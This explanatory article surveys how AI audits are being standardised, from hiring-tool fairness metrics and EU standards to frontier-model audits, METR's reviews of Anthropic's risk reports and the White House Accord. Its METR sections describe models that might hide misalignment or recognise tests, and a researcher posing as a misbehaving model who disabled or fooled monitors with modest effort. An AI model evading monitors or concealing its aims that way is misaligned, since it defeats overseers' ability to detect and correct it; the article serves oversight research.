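The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation using it decides for itself which risks to measure and how much risk to accept. NIST has also drafted guidance on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models.

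Other standards come closer to fixing a metric. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a sequence from laws to standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. Its examples of assessment procedures include an ISO/IEC specification for measuring how well a model classifies and an IEEE standard for testing the robustness of image recognition. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a procedure for rating and certifying the fairness of AI systems. Agarwal works for the Indian government department that runs the centre, so his view of it is not independent.

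IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias, sets out a process for finding and reducing bias but does not prescribe a single fairness metric for all systems. IEEE has also worked on a common method for evaluating the fairness of machine learning, numbered IEEE 3198.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing "harmonised" standards for the EU's AI Act. A provider that follows one will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

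CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, without changes, in March 2026. Approval alone does not create the legal presumption, because the European Commission must also publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore not enough to assume that a vendor's ranking tool complies with the Act.

### The ranking tool under six instruments

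The table shows what each instrument would settle for an auditor of the applicant-ranking tool. "Open" means the auditor or the company must decide.

| Instrument | Object | Metric | Acceptance criterion | Procedure | Report | Auditor competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-stage internal audit | The tool and its development | Open | Open; company's own principles | Fixed | Fixed set of documents | Open |
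| Three linked audits | The model's developer, the model and the tool | Partly fixed; four properties of the model | Open | Partly fixed | Partly fixed | Partly fixed; different skills for each audit |
| Criterion audit for New York's law | The tool and how the company manages its risks | Impact ratio | Partly fixed; 14 criteria but no minimum ratio | Fixed | Minimum contents fixed | Partly fixed; training required, but no agreed qualification |
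| Graded review | The tool and its whole development | Open | Partly fixed; levels of good practice | Fixed | Template | Open |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | The company's management of AI | Open | Fixed for management only | Fixed | Certificate template | Fixed |
| NIST risk framework | The company's management of AI risks | Open | Open | Partly fixed | Open | Open |

None of these instruments specifies whether a tool with an impact ratio of 0.78 should pass an audit. The instruments are also hard to substitute for one another. An employer who asks two vendors for "an AI audit" might get an ISO certificate from one and a set of impact ratios from the other, and could not tell from these which tool treats applicants better.

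### The case for fixing metrics now, and the case against

If every auditor uses the same metric, buyers can compare tools and regulators can spot irregular results, as Gerchick and colleagues did with New York's audits. Common rules also make it harder for a company to find a lenient auditor. Raji and colleagues cite surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results.

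At present, there is often no shared standard. Interviewees told Kim and colleagues about rules that were internal to one company and sometimes set by individual team leaders. Agarwal and Nene add that if a law requires a fairness assessment without specifying a method, companies will assess fairness inconsistently.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) describe creating fixed auditing standards as "actively harmful". In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to process and generate images, so a standard for the original product would soon have been inadequate. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began to use language models to carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier tests had not covered. A model can also become more dangerous without changing if people can combine it with better tools for biological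 design.

These examples are persuasive for tests of what general-purpose models can do, but less so for metrics such as selection rates, which auditors can calculate the same way whatever technology ranks the applicants. Benchmarks go out of date much faster as models improve. But even a stable formula can lose its legal basis. One of the 14 criteria for New York requires significance calculations to satisfy the federal guidelines on employee selection, which the US government is moving to rescind.

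Vendors can also game fixed metrics. Mökander and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A vendor that knows auditors will compare groups at the median score could adjust its tool to equalise the groups at that point and ignore differences at the much higher cut-off that employers use. A metric that suits one decision also may not suit another, as the infection tools showed.

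### Boards that keep revising the rules

Manheim and colleagues want permanent audit standards boards that update methods as the technology changes. They point to the bodies that set rules for accounting, medicines and nuclear power. A board would consult developers, auditors, governments and the public, including people whom AI systems have harmed. Its standards would cover the company's development process and safety culture as well as the finished model. Auditors would have extensive access to the company but keep its secrets, as in financial auditing.

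The companies with the most money and expertise could dominate such a board. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened in the regulation of medicines, and the designers of the criterion audit worry that it could happen with AI standards. Reserving seats for other groups would help only if those groups had the time and technical advice that the work requires.

A permanent board might also be too slow. ISO and the IEC published the rules for certifiers 19 months after the standard they certify against, and CEN took another eight months to adopt that standard unchanged. A board with its own staff could probably act faster than committees that need agreement from many national bodies, but it would still have to consult.

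If the board did act quickly, frequent revisions would make results harder to compare over time. For example, if it replaced the impact ratio at the median with the ratio at the employer's cut-off, a tool's published figure might fall from 0.9 to 0.7 although the tool had not changed. The board could avoid this confusion by numbering each version of a metric and requiring auditors to report results under both the old and new versions for a year.

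### Training a profession first

Governments can also start by developing auditing as a profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out how the UK might build a trusted market for AI assurance. The government would bring together professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could later become the basis for professional certification. The roadmap dates from the Starmer government, which left office in 2026, so it may not reflect current policy.

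The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and estimated their contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removed barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast. Third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market.

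An auditing profession would be useful under any set of standards, because someone must judge whether the evidence is good enough. But trained auditors can disagree if nobody has specified the result a system must achieve. One might fail the ranking tool because its ratio of 0.78 is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, while another might accept it because the difference is not statistically significant. Early certification could also commit auditors to methods that soon become outdated, unless they have to renew their qualifications.

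Low demand for third-party assurance is another problem. One of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it, since internal teams know the business better. A voluntary code does little to change this, but companies would have a stronger reason to hire a qualified auditor if a buyer or regulator insisted on one.

### Fixing the procedure and letting metrics vary

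Standards could also fix the procedure and the report for all AI audits while leaving the choice of metrics to each sector. Practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues favoured something similar for robustness audits. Several experts consulted by Kim and colleagues thought companies would be more willing to accept a process designed for their own field. Mökander and colleagues suggest adding application audits to approval procedures where these already exist, as they do for medical devices.

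Under this approach, every auditor would have to write down a complete claim before seeing the data, and report the underlying counts, the uncertainty and any limits on access. An authority overseeing hiring could then require selection rates at the employer's actual cut-off, and a health authority could require the share of urgent patients that a system misses. Tools could still be compared within a sector, and there is little to gain from comparing a hiring tool's impact ratio with a triage assistant's error rate.

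Publishing the counts would also make it easier to change a metric later. If the hiring authority decided to compare rejection rates as well, anyone could calculate them from the counts. In the earlier example, the tool shortlisted 70 of 500 women and 90 of 500 men, so it rejected 86% of the women and 82% of the men.

Auditors could treat the procedure as a formality. A vendor could fill in every field of the report and still choose a metric that makes its product look good. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes a dilemma for lawmakers: loose requirements change little, and overly narrow ones turn the audit into a checklist. A sector authority can reduce the risk of loose requirements by requiring at least one metric and an acceptance criterion, and the risk of a checklist audit by letting auditors add their own tests.

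Dividing the work by sector is hardest for general-purpose models. The same language model may rank job applicants, summarise medical notes and answer questions about the law, and no sector authority is responsible for all of these uses. Each authority could set metrics for the finished applications in its sector, but someone would still have to decide what to test in the model itself.

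## How are audits of the most capable AI models being standardised?

No hiring or health authority can choose metrics for a model that people use in every sector, so governments and companies are setting up audits of the developers of such models. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. In the audits it proposes, a third-party auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs extensive non-public information for both.

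### Why a common metric is hard to find

An auditor knows what an applicant-ranking tool is for, but the users of a frontier model decide its purpose themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights advocacy group, notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse such systems, and that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise.

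The worst harms are too rare for auditors to measure how often they occur. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests a day and gives decisive help with a biological weapon once in a billion requests, or about once every ten days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, an auditor would need about 3 billion trials without a failure, all resembling a competent attacker's requests. Some models may also detect that they are being tested. Auditors therefore rely on indirect evidence about whether the model can cause the harm, whether it tends to try, and whether safeguards would stop it.

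The evidence also ages quickly. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Developers hold much of the evidence that an audit needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had left contractors' chats without these classifiers for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider who tested the public product would probably have found the classifiers working. Only the company or someone with access to its internal records could have discovered the gap.

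### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and any models it uses only internally. An auditor who tested only one released model could miss a dangerous internal model, or fail to notice that managers overrule the safety team.

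Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
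| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checks | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct evidence to detect deception | As for AAL-3, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company. An AAL-2 audit could conclude with high confidence that a developer's security is poor while an AAL-1 audit of a competitor finds nothing wrong, and a buyer who treated the level as a safety grade would then choose the wrong supplier.

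Auditors' access depends on the level and scope of the audit. It can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The proposal also suggests that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which is a problem if the model being audited writes it.

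The audits would follow a standard process, but auditors could choose their methods and change the scope when they found something unexpected. They would also define their own metrics and criteria, unlike EY, for example, which took Facebook's definitions as given. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Every report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board would get the full report, and the public could get a summary or a redacted version.

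To keep conclusions up to date, auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, review the company again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. They would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when any of them stopped being true. None of the reports examined for *Audit Cards* listed such conditions.

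The proposal leaves the metrics open partly because the methods are immature. It warns that frontier audits could turn into a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry. It recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, similar to the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body would resemble the standards boards that Manheim and colleagues want, with more emphasis on disciplining auditors.

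The proposal acknowledges that audits also need meaningful safety standards to audit against, but does not supply them. Some of its contributors have an interest in demand for auditing because they work for organisations that could carry out such audits, such as the safety-testing company UL Solutions.

### A review of one developer's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period up to 15 July. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

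Anthropic supports this rating with eight claims, roughly as follows. Its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. The misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause much harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed. If a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

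The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or recognise tests more often. Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

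The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

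It may seem contradictory to accept the conclusion and reject much of the argument. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why it isn't:

risk = chance of undetected misalignment × chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards

If the chance of undetected misalignment is 10%, and a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe 0.5% of the time, the risk of catastrophe is 0.05%. If the next model is more capable, so that a misaligned version could cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, the risk rises to 2%. That is forty times as high, even though the auditor knows as much about the model's aims as before.

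A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities therefore has to be checked again for each stronger model. METR published its review on 20 October, three months after the period it covered. By then, Anthropic had produced Claude Mythos 5.1, and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed three weeks later.

METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) describes an earlier test of the monitoring, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR nevertheless thinks this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The monitoring is therefore much stronger against a model that has to write out its plans than against one that can plan without leaving a readable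 record.

The October review is good evidence that Anthropic's argument has gaps, since the company had a strong incentive to present its case well. It is weaker evidence that risk was low, because METR could not independently check whether the internal report left out incidents or test results.

### How access changed from one review to the next

METR had quite different access to Anthropic for two reviews. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received an unredacted risk report, an unredacted internal critique of that report and written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), it received an unredacted report and other materials.

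METR (2026) also assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before Anthropic released the model. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic but ran a few tests itself, including one on open-ended research and one on speeding up the training of a small language model.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a high-access assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The table compares the three most recent arrangements.

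| Subject and month in 2026 | What METR received | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment risk, October | The internal Risk Report | Could veto the review or redact any part; did neither |
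| AI-accelerated research, November | The private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Better access led METR to a more critical finding. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It also concluded that the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

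However, readers could check less of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but outsiders cannot check this.

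### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. The companies are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings and the company's response.

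Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped to design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Customers might still take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

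She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of assessments. Schellman, the company she runs, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her criticism is still plausible because the problem has appeared elsewhere. New York's hiring law defines independence, but the State Comptroller's staff found potential violations of it.

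The accord also depends on the companies' willingness to follow it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

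### Three state laws

Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on third-party AI audits in 2026. The table is based on the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, so it is not neutral on their merits.

| State | Measure | What it does |
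|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an annual independent third-party audit, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
| California | SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
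| Virginia | HB 797 | Directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license third-party auditors |

Illinois is the only one of the three that requires developers to be audited. Its law also requires each developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its plan, but companies with different plans would be audited against different commitments. The same problem arose in the EU, where platforms were audited against their own benchmarks.

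California has started by requiring auditors to register, which makes it possible to exclude incompetent or dishonest firms. New York City can't do this because it does not approve auditors. If California reads "AI audit" broadly, journalists and academics who test systems uninvited might also need to register, because the state bans unregistered audits. Virginia's legislature may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

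### Testing by governments

Government institutes can test models without relying on an auditor the developer chose. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body that tests such models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft. Tests by the American and British institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

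The institutes have also begun to work together. Korea and Singapore recently completed joint tests of whether AI agents leak data. If institutes in several countries accepted the same tests, a developer would not have to repeat them in each one. But according to the OECD article, evaluations should also account for different languages, cultures and uses, which limits how widely a common test can be used. A test of whether an agent reveals a stored password transfers easily from Korea to Singapore, while whether a chatbot responds well to a suicidal teenager depends much more on language and local services.

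These tests mostly examine models, and the US agreements are voluntary, so the tests are a poor substitute for auditing how a company runs its safeguards. For instance, testing the model before release would not have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, which was a failure in the company's operations.

### How much of the evidence should be public?

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

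These reasons differ in strength. A description of how to get past a bioweapon filter could cause serious harm, and readers lose little if the auditor only confirms that the weakness exists. Commercial secrecy protects the company's position, though Anthropic's argument about accelerating other developers also concerns safety if faster competitors would take less care. But that argument could justify withholding almost any informative finding about research speed, which was the subject of the November assessment.

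In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works for METR but was giving her own view, argues that it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI. She says the claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She therefore thinks third parties should investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

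Publication would let companies copy each other's safety methods, which they can't easily share in private, and would let outside scientists help set standards. It would also show which evaluators do good work, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell a careful investigation from a superficial one.

Her argument is strongest for misalignment, where METR found Anthropic's methods inadequate even though the company had set out its claims in detail. It applies less to plain factual claims. An auditor can already check whether a filter ran on all of a company's traffic without a new science.

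Poorly designed audits can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a law too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among the advantages of an audit that it can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care, but a superficial audit could give a careless company the same defence.

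### Which findings can be compared across companies today?

The closest thing to a common audit so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which METR assessed four companies over the same period. Using one assessor removes the differences between auditors that complicate the EU's platform audits, but companies still differed in what they allowed METR to publish. The public version omits some supporting details without an explicit note, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It also let companies withdraw silently from the pilot.

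An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, but METR still needs developers to give it access for future evaluations. Independence rules that cover only fees and shares would not address this dependence.

Some kinds of finding are nevertheless much easier to compare than others.

| Finding | Comparable today? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
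| Scores on identical tasks, from one evaluator using the same tools and budget | Mostly | Models may differ in how often they recognise a test |
| Whether a named safeguard ran on all of a company's traffic | Yes, if auditors can inspect the logs | Companies must mean the same thing by "all traffic" |
| Share of simulated misbehaviour that monitoring catches | Not yet | Auditors use different attacks |
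| Whether a company has crossed its own risk threshold | No | Each company writes its own threshold |
| An overall rating such as "low risk" | No | Ratings rest on different definitions, evidence and judgement |

Scores for monitoring systems can mislead when auditors use different tests. Suppose one company's monitors catch 95 of 100 simulated sabotage attempts and another's catch 70 of 100. If the first company's auditor used crude attempts and the second's used subtle ones, the second company may have the better monitors. Auditors could compare the monitors by running the same attempts at both companies, but they would need to keep the attempts secret and adapt them to each company's software.

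Anyone can already compare the terms of audits, such as whether the auditor saw internal records or only a report, whether the company could veto publication, and how much the company redacted. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic in both October and November, but its October agreement deserves less weight because it rested on one document, while in November METR had extensive internal data. These comparisons don't show which company is safer.
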